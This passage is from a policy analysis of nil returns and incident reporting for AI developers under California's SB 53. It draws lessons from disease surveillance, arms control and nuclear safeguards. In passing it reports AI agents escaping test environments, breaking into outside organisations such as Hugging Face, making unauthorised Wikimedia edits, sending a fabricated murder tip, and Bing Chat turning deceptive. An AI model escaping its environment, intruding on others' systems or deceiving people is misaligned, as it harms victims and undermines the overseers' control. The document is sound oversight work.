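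The objection to requiring prompt reports of every escape is that Cal OES could receive too many to handle. If one developer can lose control of its agents more than 80 times, many of the reports could concern agents that got no further than a neighbouring machine in the same laboratory. A developer could instead report intrusions into other people's systems within days and list contained escapes in its quarterly summary. The list would show whether escapes were becoming more frequent, and a developer with none would have to say so.

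### The first yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about critical safety incidents. As of early December 2026, the first report was not yet due. It should cover every incident Cal OES has reviewed since the law took effect, but leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

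Under Cal OES's interpretation, the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, so it should not appear in the office's first report even if OpenAI reported it voluntarily. That report could record no critical safety incidents for 2026 unless another event met the definition and was reported to Cal OES.

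## What a nil return or silence shows

Even if Cal OES reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, some may have happened. The office can count only events that developers report and that it judges to meet the definition. A developer that files a nil return or sends nothing may also have had incidents.

### Explanations for silence

Suppose a quarter passes and a developer sends no incident report. There are six possible explanations:

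- Nothing reportable happened.
- Something happened, but nobody at the developer detected it.
- Staff detected an event but judged it outside the legal definition.
- The report is late.
- The developer thinks it has no duty to report.
- The developer knows it should report an event and is concealing it.

A compulsory nil return rules out some of the possible explanations for silence. A developer that files one on time is not late, and it evidently accepts that it has a duty to report. It can still conceal an event, but it has to make a false statement instead of doing nothing. The return does not reveal events that nobody detected or that staff judged outside the definition. A developer can make either mistake in good faith, and its return will look the same as one from a developer that had nothing to report.

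Both mistakes are realistic. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not previously been "discovered or disclosed". That wording leaves open how many incidents the firms had missed and how many they had kept quiet about.

*Profitable Panic*, a commentary newsletter from AI Central, reports that an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about a murder to a Philadelphia website in July 2026, and that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September. If a law had required developers to report such events, a nil return for July and August filed in mid-September would have been honest but incorrect.

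What a nil return shows depends on the definition of a reportable event, which varies by jurisdiction. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials put the Hugging Face attack below their reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it. A developer could therefore truthfully file a nil return in one jurisdiction and report the same event in another. An authority could learn more by asking developers to list the events they considered but decided not to report.

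### No assessment to report

The meaning of a nil return about safety measures depends on what the developer is reporting. It is good news if a developer truthfully reports no incidents, but worrying if it truthfully reports having no risk assessment, because that may mean nobody made one.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* interprets California's duty to summarise "any assessment" as requiring developers to file every quarter "even when nothing has changed", and warns that the filings could become a formality. The act probably doesn't require a filing from a developer that made no assessment. If it did, the warning would be fair, because a developer can easily send a one-line return without thinking. The return would be more useful if the developer also had to state when it last made an assessment and why it had not made another.

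Most of the explanations for a missing incident report have a counterpart for assessments:

| Explanation | Incidents | Safety assessments | After a nil return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to report | No reportable event happened | The developer made no assessment | Still possible |
| Not noticed | Nobody detected the event | A team made an assessment, but the staff who file did not know about it | Still possible |
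| Outside the definition | Staff decided that the event did not qualify | Staff classed the work as ordinary testing, or the harm as too small | Still possible |
| Late | Staff have not finished the report | Staff have not finished the summary | Ruled out, unless the matter comes to light after filing |
| No duty | The developer thinks the law does not cover it | The same | Ruled out for the company, though it may still think one of its models exempt |
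| Concealment | The developer hides the event | The developer hides an unfavourable assessment | Still possible, but only through a false statement |

If a company has no duty to file reports, outsiders may never learn whether it investigated a known problem. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became deceptive and aggressive. Microsoft never published a report on the episode, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The public knew about the behaviour but had no account of what Microsoft had tested beforehand or found out afterwards.

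Returns on incidents and assessments should be read together. If a developer reports no incidents and no assessments for the same quarter, the lack of assessments is a reason to doubt that it would have noticed an incident.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Here it gives the chance that a reportable event happened, given that the developer filed a nil return:

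P(event | nil return) = P(event) × P(nil return | event) ÷ P(nil return)

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the return arrives, the official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer had a reportable event during the quarter. If it had one, there is a 70 per cent chance that it detected the event, and if it did, an 80 per cent chance that it reported it. The other 20 per cent covers both concealment and honest misjudgements about what counts as reportable. Every developer files a return, and none reports an event that didn't happen.

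1. The chance that an event leads to a report is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.
2. The chance that an event leads to a nil return instead is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.
3. The chance of an event followed by a nil return is 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.176.
4. The chance of no event, which always leads to a nil return, is 0.60.
5. The total chance of a nil return is 0.176 + 0.60 = 0.776.
6. The chance of an event, given a nil return, is 0.176 ÷ 0.776, or about 23 per cent.

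The nil return therefore lowers the official's estimate from 40 to 23 per cent. This is useful, but nearly one in four nil returns would still come from a developer that had a reportable event.

Suppose the law requires a report only after an event, and 70 per cent of developers comply. The other 30 per cent never report, but are as likely as the rest to have an event.

1. The chance that an event leads to a report is 0.70 × 0.56 = 0.392.
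2. The chance that an event leads to silence is 1 − 0.392 = 0.608.
3. The chance of an event followed by silence is 0.40 × 0.608 = 0.2432.
4. The chance of no event, which always leads to silence, is 0.60.
5. The chance of an event, given silence, is 0.2432 ÷ 0.8432, or about 29 per cent.

The official can be only six percentage points more confident that no event occurred after a nil return than after silence, because in both cases the main uncertainty is whether the developer would have noticed an event and chosen to report it.

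If detection and reporting both rise to 95 per cent, and every developer files, the nil return becomes much more informative:

1. The chance that an event leads to a report is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.
2. The chance that an event leads to a nil return is 0.0975.
3. The chance of an event followed by a nil return is 0.40 × 0.0975 = 0.039.
4. The chance of an event, given a nil return, is 0.039 ÷ 0.639, or about 6 per cent.

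Monitoring matters as much as honesty because the chance that a developer reports an event is the chance that it detects the event multiplied by the chance that it reports what it detects. If the developer in the first calculation reported everything it detected but detected only 70 per cent of events, a nil return would leave a 17 per cent chance of an event. If it detected everything but reported only 80 per cent, the figure would be 12 per cent. Perfect monitoring would help more than perfect honesty here because the developer's detection rate was lower than its reporting rate.

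OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory during training and evaluation is therefore also relevant to nil returns. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. An authority could also ask each developer to state in its nil return what share of its agents' activity it monitored.

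How much a nil return shows also depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same 70 and 80 per cent chances, a nil return lowers a starting estimate of 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, and one of 80 per cent to about 64 per cent. An official should therefore trust a nil return less if it comes from a developer that runs thousands of experimental agents, where a reportable event is more likely to begin with. If each quarter is independent and starts at 40 per cent, four nil returns in a row still leave about a 64 per cent chance of at least one reportable event during the year.

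A missing return can raise the official's estimate of the chance of an event when the law requires every developer to file. Suppose the estimate starts at 40 per cent. Developers with no event fail to file 5 per cent of the time, through carelessness, and those with an event fail to file 10 per cent of the time, because some prefer silence to a false statement. The chance of an event, given a missing return, is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.03), or about 57 per cent. If developers must report only after an event, silence lowers the estimate, because most developers with nothing to report are silent.

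Nobody has measured these chances for AI developers. The calculation is still a useful guide to which facts an official should ask for.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

An argument in economics, often called the unravelling argument, holds that silence should reveal bad news even when the law doesn't require disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In the short version in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the firm with the best news discloses first, then the firm with the next best, and so on.

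Suppose four developers had 0, 1, 2 and 3 agents escape from their test environments in a quarter. Officials know the four totals but not which developer had which. Disclosure is voluntary, but a developer that discloses has to tell the truth.

1. If all four stay silent, officials assume that each had the average, 1.5 escapes. The developers with 0 and 1 look worse than they are, so they disclose.
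2. Officials now know that the silent developers had 2 and 3, and assume 2.5 for each. The developer with 2 discloses.
3. Only the developer with 3 is left, and officials can work out its total from its silence.

The argument assumes that each developer knows its own total, that officials know that it does, that disclosure costs nothing, and that officials can verify the disclosure.

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that the silent party always has information. If a company may not have any, outsiders can't treat its silence as an admission. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, includes Dye's model and a related one by Jung and Kwon (1988).

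The escapes example shows why. Suppose each developer has an even chance of never having counted its escapes, and one that didn't count cannot prove this. Each of the four possible totals may then belong to a developer that counted or one that didn't, which gives eight equally likely cases. Developers that counted 0 or 1 disclose, which leaves six silent cases: four in which the developer didn't count, with true totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two in which it counted 2 or 3. The average total in these cases is 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8. A developer that counted 2 or 3 therefore looks better if it stays silent, and the unravelling stops.

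A compulsory return can remove ignorance as an excuse for silence by making every developer either give its total or state that it did not count. Officials can then ask those that did not count why not. A developer that files nothing is breaking the rule and can no longer pass for one that merely doesn't know. However, the form must include a question about whether the developer checked. Otherwise, a developer that never checked could enter "nothing to report" and still use ignorance as an excuse.

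Ignorance would have been a weak excuse under the 2024 US proposal, since a company knows roughly how much computation it has used for training. But a developer may not know that its agents have escaped, so a question about monitoring is more necessary for nil returns about incidents than for those about training.

In these models a company can withhold information but cannot lie. Because real companies can lie, a compulsory return works only if they risk being caught and punished for filing a false one. Studies in other fields have measured how often filers send false nil returns.

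A company may also have legitimate reasons for silence. Smith's notes include a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure harms the company, as it would if a developer's report described its security weaknesses. Confidential filing reduces that harm but doesn't eliminate it, because the file can leak. *Silence is Safest* concerns companies that are unsure what their audience wants to hear. An AI developer might well be unsure, because evidence that its model is very good at hacking could impress investors but alarm regulators.

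### How people read missing information

The unravelling argument also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or show nothing, but could not show a false number. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

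Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The theory predicts that they would show every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers would treat every blank as a 1. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing numbers unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold.

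Officials are more experienced than players in a laboratory game, but they may get less feedback. They rarely learn what a missing report would have disclosed, and when they do, it may be months later, after a journalist or a victim has found out. An official who assumes that a quarter with no report was safe could therefore go uncorrected for a long time. A column about the experiment on the economics website VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI reports, an authority could do this by publishing a list of missing returns and the developers that failed to file them.

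AI developers' silence about changes to their safety frameworks gives some evidence of how selectively they report. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive published frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' explanations of them. For 64 per cent of material changes, a reader of the explanation alone would not have learned that the particular commitment had changed or in which direction. The figure was 30 per cent on a more lenient count, which accepted a vague reference to the type of commitment.

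By the stricter measure, developers failed to mention 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write a large organisation's list of changes may not know about all of them, which would produce gaps but not a bias towards hiding the bad ones. Alternatively, the organisation may present itself as better than its conduct justifies, in which case readers would hear less about unfavourable changes. The 18-point gap supports the second explanation, but carelessness must also account for a lot of the silence, since developers left out about half of their improvements.

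Even if the bias is real, silence may be only weak evidence about a particular change. Zhu found that 75 per cent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Combining that figure with the rates of silence gives a roughly 80 per cent chance that an unmentioned change did so, only five points higher than for any change. The results also depend on judgement. An AI system coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed a large part of its work, and no other person coded them independently.

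Anyone can check an explanation of changes to a framework by comparing the two published versions. No similar check exists for unreported incidents, so carelessness and bias are harder to detect in incident reporting.

### False statements and omissions

A nil return is a statement that an authority can try to prove false. When a developer says nothing, the authority must first show that the developer had a duty to speak, because silence is not unlawful in itself.

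A missing incident report is hard to punish. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty when a large frontier developer "fails to report an incident as required". The Attorney General would have to prove that the developer was covered, that an event happened and met the definition, that the developer discovered it, and that the deadline passed. The state could prove most of this only if it had already found the unreported incident.

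If the law required a nil return, the Attorney General could act against a developer that didn't file one, even without knowing whether anything had happened. Proving a return false would still require evidence of the hidden event, but the developer could no longer claim that it had no duty to file, and the state would have a dated statement to check against records. If the return had to cover every agent that left its test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt, there would also be much less argument about whether an event was serious enough to count.

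A dispute in September 2026 shows how much an authority has to prove when a company has said nothing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. To win a penalty, California would have to show what OpenAI's framework required, that the requirement applied to those models, and that nothing else OpenAI published satisfied it. If OpenAI had filed a statement that it had published every assessment it promised, the state could check that statement directly.

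California's ban on false statements may not cover every false nil return, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the ban as covering statements about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework. A critical safety incident need not involve a catastrophic risk, since the theft of model weights counts if it injures one person. A developer that falsely denied such a theft might argue that its statement fell outside the ban. If the state introduces nil returns, it should make a false return a violation in its own right.

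The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This protects a developer whose good monitoring system missed an unusual event, which seems right. A developer that had switched off its monitoring might sincerely believe that nothing had happened, but would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable. The exemption should therefore encourage developers to monitor, as long as courts require the belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

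Lawyers will try to weaken the return by writing that the company "is not aware of" any reportable event. That wording is more honest than a flat denial, because no developer can be certain that nothing happened, but it is harder to prove false. An authority could accept it if the developer also described what it had monitored and who had checked the results. A false description would be much easier to disprove than a false claim of ignorance.

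ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Nil returns would not solve this, but they would give each of those sources a specific statement to contradict. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can already tell the authorities if a company fails to report an incident or makes false statements about its framework. An employee who knows about an escape may find it easier to act if the company has denied it in writing than if it has sent nothing.

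### More reports can mean better monitoring

A developer may also file more reports because it detects more of its incidents, not because it is less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in a year and report every one they detect. One detects 95 per cent and reports 19, while the other detects 40 per cent and reports 8. Ranking them by reports would make the developer with better monitoring look more than twice as dangerous.

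Trends can mislead in the same way. If the developer with poor monitoring halved its incidents to 10 and began detecting 95 per cent of them, its reports would rise slightly, from 8 to 9 or 10, even though it had become much safer.

Closer attention probably contributed to the discoveries that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget, Anthropic said in July that its models had escaped their test environments and broken into three outside organisations. If developers find old incidents because they have started to look, disclosures rise without any change in how dangerous their models are.

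But reports can also rise because more incidents are happening. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, predicts that incidents will become more frequent and consequential as models improve, so officials cannot assume that every increase comes from better monitoring. They also need context for the count, including how much the developer's agents were used, because ten escapes in a thousand agent runs would be far more worrying than ten in ten million. AI Central makes a related complaint about news coverage, which it says ignores how often AI systems work without incident.

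It also helps to know how each incident was discovered. A developer that finds most of its own incidents is probably monitoring well, whereas one that usually hears about them from victims is not. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. AI Central reports that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits on its sites. Officials could also compare the numbers of minor and serious incidents. Better monitoring should mostly add minor ones, so a rise in serious harm is harder to attribute to better monitoring.

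If officials, journalists or investors penalise developers simply for reporting more, developers have a reason to look less carefully for incidents, and their nil returns become less reliable. A developer that reported 12 contained escapes in one quarter and none in the next may have fixed the problem, but the authority should ask whether it also changed its monitoring.

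## How nil returns have worked in other fields

Health ministries, disarmament bodies and environmental regulators have collected self-reported returns for decades. Their records show how often filers send nothing, how a zero can be wrong and what evidence exposes the error. Polio programmes have the best method for judging whether a zero is correct, because they know roughly how many cases a working surveillance system should find.

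### Zero reporting in disease surveillance

Under zero reporting, a clinic or hospital sends health officials a return on a fixed day even if it has seen no cases. A Lebanese ministerial decision of December 2001 required this of every public and private hospital. According to *Converting the existing disease surveillance from a paper-based to an electronic-based system*, a designated member of staff searches the wards each week, enters the number of cases of each listed disease and sends the form to the district surveillance team, with a name and contact details. A zero on this form should therefore mean that a named person searched the wards and found no cases of that disease.

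Many health facilities file nothing. *Factors associated with adequate weekly reporting for disease surveillance data* followed 175 health facilities in Nairobi over twelve weeks in 2013, and 71 of them (41 per cent) did not send a single weekly report. A shortage of forms may often have been the cause, since 41 per cent of the facilities had run out at some point in the previous three months. Officials can reduce this kind of non-reporting by following up. *Implementation of fireworks-related injury surveillance in Metro Manila, Philippines, 2023–2024* describes how staff reminded hospitals that had not reported that day to send a zero report, and classed those that still sent nothing as non-reporting.

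Reminders produce more nil returns, but officials still have to decide whether to believe them. This is hard with polio because most infections cause no paralysis. *The role of genetic sequencing and analysis in the polio eradication programme* reports that the virus paralyses only one in 200 to 1,000 of the people it infects. Health workers therefore report every child with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness with several causes besides polio, and laboratories test stool samples for the virus.

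Paralysis from causes other than polio gives officials a background rate, because it occurs whether or not polio is present. The World Health Organization (WHO) expects a sufficiently sensitive system to find at least two such cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a district finds none, its clinics would probably have missed a child with polio too.

The size of the district matters. If cases occur independently, the chance of finding none when the expected number is λ is:

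P(no cases) = e^−λ

At the WHO rate, a district with 50,000 children should find an average of one case a year. Even with perfect detection, it has a 37 per cent chance of finding none in one year and a 14 per cent chance of finding none in two. A province with 500,000 children should find an average of ten a year, and its chance of finding none with perfect detection is about 1 in 22,000. Once the expected number of cases reaches about three, a zero is hard to attribute to luck, because the chance of finding none is below 5 per cent.

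Two districts in Zimbabwe show what officials can learn by following up a zero. Bikita had found no cases of acute flaccid paralysis for two years when Pomerai, Mudyiradima and colleagues interviewed 31 health workers at 14 health centres. Their paper, *Evaluation of the Acute Flacid Paralysis (AFP) Surveillance System in Bikita District* (2014), reported that the system had missed one case, that health workers knew little about which symptoms to report, and that mothers were not bringing paralysed children to the clinics. Mwenezi found no cases in 2017. *Evaluation of the acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance system in Mwenezi district* (Muzondo, Shamu and colleagues, 2018) attributed this to the district's size, its bad roads and the lack of a dedicated vehicle. A single district could find no cases for a year or two by chance, so the zeros alone were weak evidence of a problem, but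 they gave the researchers a reason to investigate.

A country can have a good national figure and still contain such places. In 2020 Angola reported 2.4 cases per 100,000 children, above the benchmark, but *Surveillance to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* calculates that only 37 per cent of its people lived in areas that met both this benchmark and the target for adequate stool samples. Pakistan reported 20.2 per 100,000 in 2023, ten times the benchmark, but *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* describes gaps at district level. Pakistan's figure also shows that the benchmark is a minimum and that the number of cases a country finds depends on how hard its health workers look.

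Officials can also check the returns against hospital records. After a polio event in the Chinese province of Sichuan in 2019, health teams searched 31.6 million patient records at 778 institutions for words such as "paralysis" and "limp". *Analysis of a Sabin-Strain Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Response* reports that the teams found 289 cases of acute flaccid paralysis since May 2016, of which doctors had already reported 279. None of the other ten patients had polio. Zero reporting began there only in June 2019, so the result mostly measures the older system, which had missed about 3.5 per cent of the cases in the records. Such a search can't find a child who never reached a clinic, which was part of the problem in Bikita.

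Malaria researchers have estimated how strongly a clinic's report of zero cases indicates that its area is free of malaria, which depends on how many patients the clinic tests. *Freedom from infection* compares two clinics that both reported no malaria over long periods. One consistently tested many patients, and the researchers' model gave a probability close to 1 that its area was free of malaria. The other tested one or two people a month although it saw an average of 337 patients with fever. For that clinic, the model's estimate of true infections varied between 0 and 150 per 10,000 people.

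### Arms and biological weapons

Governments can send nil returns to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which records their yearly exports and imports of major weapons such as tanks and warships. In *Submission of national reports to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2025), the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, reminds them that reports are due by 31 May, "including nil reports and rolling nil returns if appropriate". A rolling nil return covers more than one year. It saves work for a country that hardly trades in arms, but the office receives no new statement in the later years, so it is less clear whether the country still has nothing to report.

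Most governments don't report to the Register. Figures from the ATT Secretariat, which serves the separate Arms Trade Treaty, add up to between 65 and 79 reports a year for 2021 to 2025, or roughly 34 to 41 per cent of the UN's 193 members. More than 110 governments reported in most years of the early 2000s. The Register has one built-in check, because exporters and importers both report. If one country lists a sale of tanks to another that filed a nil return, at least one of them has made a mistake or lied.

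The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and related matters. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), they added a cover form in 1991 on which a government can tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare". Every member is supposed to send a return by 15 April each year, even if it ticks only those boxes.

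Participation has grown slowly and unevenly. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the convention's meetings. The earlier figures come from the support unit.

| Year | Returns received |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1991 | 43 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2010 | 71 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |

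2021 was the first year in which at least half of the members filed returns, and about 60 per cent filed in 2024. Until 2006 the UN had no explicit authority to send reminders. Since then, its small support unit has sent one to every government three months before the deadline, and it now also trains officials to fill in the forms. The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to a transcript of a meeting that month (United Nations, 2025). Many of the officials who prepare returns have no legal power to demand information from other parts of their government, so some returns are probably missing because officials don't have the information.

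The returns get little scrutiny. The support unit has no mandate to analyse them, and it told the same meeting that they were not designed for assessing compliance. In its earlier poll of about 60 national officials at a workshop, only 7 per cent regularly looked at other countries' returns, and 29 per cent never did. Governments also fill in the "nothing new" box in different ways, which makes nil returns hard to count. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access among the system's weaknesses.

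The Soviet Union had the largest known secret to hide, yet Moscow has sent a return for every year since the exchange began in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that the Soviets published a list that autumn of about 20 laboratories equipped for very dangerous organisms, four of them military. The date suggests that the list was their contribution to the first exchange, due on 15 October. It showed no work on anthrax at any of the four military sites, although one was in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak had killed many people in 1979. US officials already believed that a leak from that laboratory had started the outbreak.

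The list left out an entire weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The outbreak gave foreign governments grounds for suspicion, but they got much firmer evidence in October 1989, when the director of one of the main research facilities defected to Britain. The US and British governments confronted Moscow in March 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted it in 1992 under American pressure.

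Leitenberg also writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, though Gorbachev certainly knew that the programme existed. Leaders may therefore sign a return without knowing everything it omits. According to the National Defense University, a US military institution, what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists and administrators in its civilian branch. The official documents are still secret.

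### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in Iraq that a declaration can be accurate about the material it lists and still omit other nuclear work. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material and facilities. IAEA inspectors checked the declarations by measuring the material, examining the accounts and applying seals. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, the main research centre, and accounted for the declared reactor fuel. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no routine reason to enter. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but it rarely did and had little information about where to look.

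After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to declare any material usable in nuclear weapons and any related facilities. Iraq first replied that it had none, which was in effect a nil return. Within days it acknowledged the material already under safeguards, but not its secret programme. Satellite images and a defector's information led inspectors to that programme. In late June they photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium, and in early July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme. In September inspectors seized documents about the design of a bomb.

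The IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States adopt it voluntarily, and more than 140 have done so. It gives inspectors several ways to test whether a declaration is complete:

- The state declares much more than nuclear material. It describes every building on a nuclear site, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, and factories that make items such as centrifuge parts.
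- Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other locations to resolve a question about the declaration.
- They can take environmental samples, such as swabs from walls and equipment. Enriched uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean away.
- The state reports its exports of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter, so the agency can compare one country's exports with another's declared activities.

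The protocol also includes a nil return. A state updates most of its declaration by 15 May each year, and if nothing has changed, it has to confirm this.

The IAEA limits its conclusions to what it has the power to check. If a state has a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, the agency concludes only that the declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It extends that conclusion to all of the state's nuclear material only if the protocol is in force and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Similarly, an AI authority that has not looked for unreported incidents could write "developers reported no incidents" rather than "no incidents occurred".

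### Self-reported pollution

Factories in the United States estimate their releases of listed chemicals for a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested these estimates partly by comparing reported air emissions with the concentrations that government monitors had measured. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

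A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from factories that don't report, and its readings change with the wind. A mismatch in one town therefore proves little about the local factory, though a pattern across many towns is harder to dismiss.

Their second test used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many sets of naturally varying numbers:

P(first digit is d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

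About 30 per cent of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton looked for chemicals whose monitor readings showed the expected kind of decline in how often each first digit appeared, from 1 to 9, and checked whether the factories' figures for the same chemicals showed it too. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that factories were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

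The test can't distinguish fraud from carelessness, since a factory that rounds its figures or repeats last year's estimate may also depart from the expected pattern. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied Benford's law to lead emissions reports over time and found that they had become more accurate, which the paper called a puzzle.

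Neither test helps much with missing filings. A factory that handles less than a threshold amount of a chemical normally doesn't have to report on it, and the studies compared figures from factories that did report. Benford's law can't be used to check nil returns, because zero has no first digit from 1 to 9.

### What carries over to AI

Administering nil returns should be easier for AI than for any of these fields. A health ministry may have to chase thousands of clinics, whereas the Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover at most 15 companies. An official could telephone every company that missed a deadline, and no company would miss one for lack of forms. The Lebanese practice of naming the person who searched and the malaria researchers' use of testing effort would also transfer directly. Officials could treat a nil return based on very few monitored agent runs as they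 would treat one from the clinic that tested two patients a month.

Polio's background rate does not carry over. No defensible background rate of AI incidents exists today against which an authority could judge a run of zeros, because AI lacks each of the things that make the polio rate work:

| What a background rate needs | Polio surveillance | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A stable definition | Sudden limp paralysis in a child, whatever the cause | Definitions differ between jurisdictions, and California may change its own |
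| A known population | The number of children under 15 | The number of agent runs, which developers do not have to report |
| A fairly steady supply of cases | Causes other than polio keep producing them | New models, tools and safeguards can change the rate within months |
| A reliable comparison | Places with good surveillance | No developer that outsiders know to have found all its incidents |

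The 80-odd losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI can't show how many incidents other developers should expect to report, because they come from one company in an exceptional year and nobody outside the company knows how many agent runs produced them. An official who applied that figure to a smaller developer with different models could mistake an honest nil return for a lie.

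An authority could begin to estimate an expected rate by collecting reports of less serious events. The closest equivalent to non-polio paralysis would be a contained escape, or a monitoring alert that staff investigated and found harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparable developers record one contained escape for every 100,000 monitored agent runs. A developer with 400,000 such runs would expect to record four, and would have about a 2 per cent chance of recording none. If it reported none, the official would have good reason to ask how its monitoring worked.

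That calculation assumes that escapes occur independently, which is wrong when hundreds of agents act together, as they did against Hugging Face. Clustered incidents make long quiet periods more common, so a zero would be weaker evidence of poor detection than the formula implies. A developer with better safeguards would also record fewer escapes, whereas polio vaccination does not reduce paralysis from other causes.

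Developers might also adjust their figures once they knew what officials expected. A company could set its alarms to go off at trivial events and so reach the expected number of alerts. Polio programmes have some protection against padding because each reported child should provide stool samples. An AI authority would similarly need to examine the logs behind a sample of alerts.

Planted tests would avoid the need for a background rate. A developer, or preferably an outside evaluator, could stage harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team and count how many the team caught. If it caught 19 out of 20, its nil return would deserve much more confidence than one from a team that caught eight. This would measure the detection rate that the Bayes' rule calculation had to assume, though only for the kinds of escape the evaluator thought to stage.

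An authority can work out how many safety assessments to expect from the promises in a developer's own framework, but only if it knows about every model they apply to. A developer might tell nobody about a model it wanted to hide.

Iraq and the Soviet Union are closer parallels for such deliberate concealment than a badly equipped clinic. Their declarations failed because nobody could check what they omitted. The evidence came later, from defectors, satellite images, physical samples and seized documents. The IAEA now has a legal right to look for undeclared work in states that accept the protocol. California's law gives Cal OES no comparable right to enter a developer's premises or search its systems.

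## Checking reports against company records and staff

Cal OES can't search a developer's premises, so if it doubts a nil return, it needs evidence from people with access to information inside the company. Officials with stronger powers can demand documents, auditors can examine records, and employees can report what they know. Outsiders can also compare a company's actions with the promises in its published safety framework.

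| Check | What someone compares | What it tests best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official request | The filing with documents the authority demands | Correctness | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| Audit | The filing with a sample of internal records | Both, if the auditor starts from the records | The company usually pays the auditor, and undetected events leave little to find |
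| Whistleblower | The filing with what an employee saw | Completeness | Someone has to know about the omission and risk a career to report it |
| Outside comparison | Published promises with published conduct | Correctness of a company's claim that it kept its promises | Outsiders can't see internal events |

### Official requests

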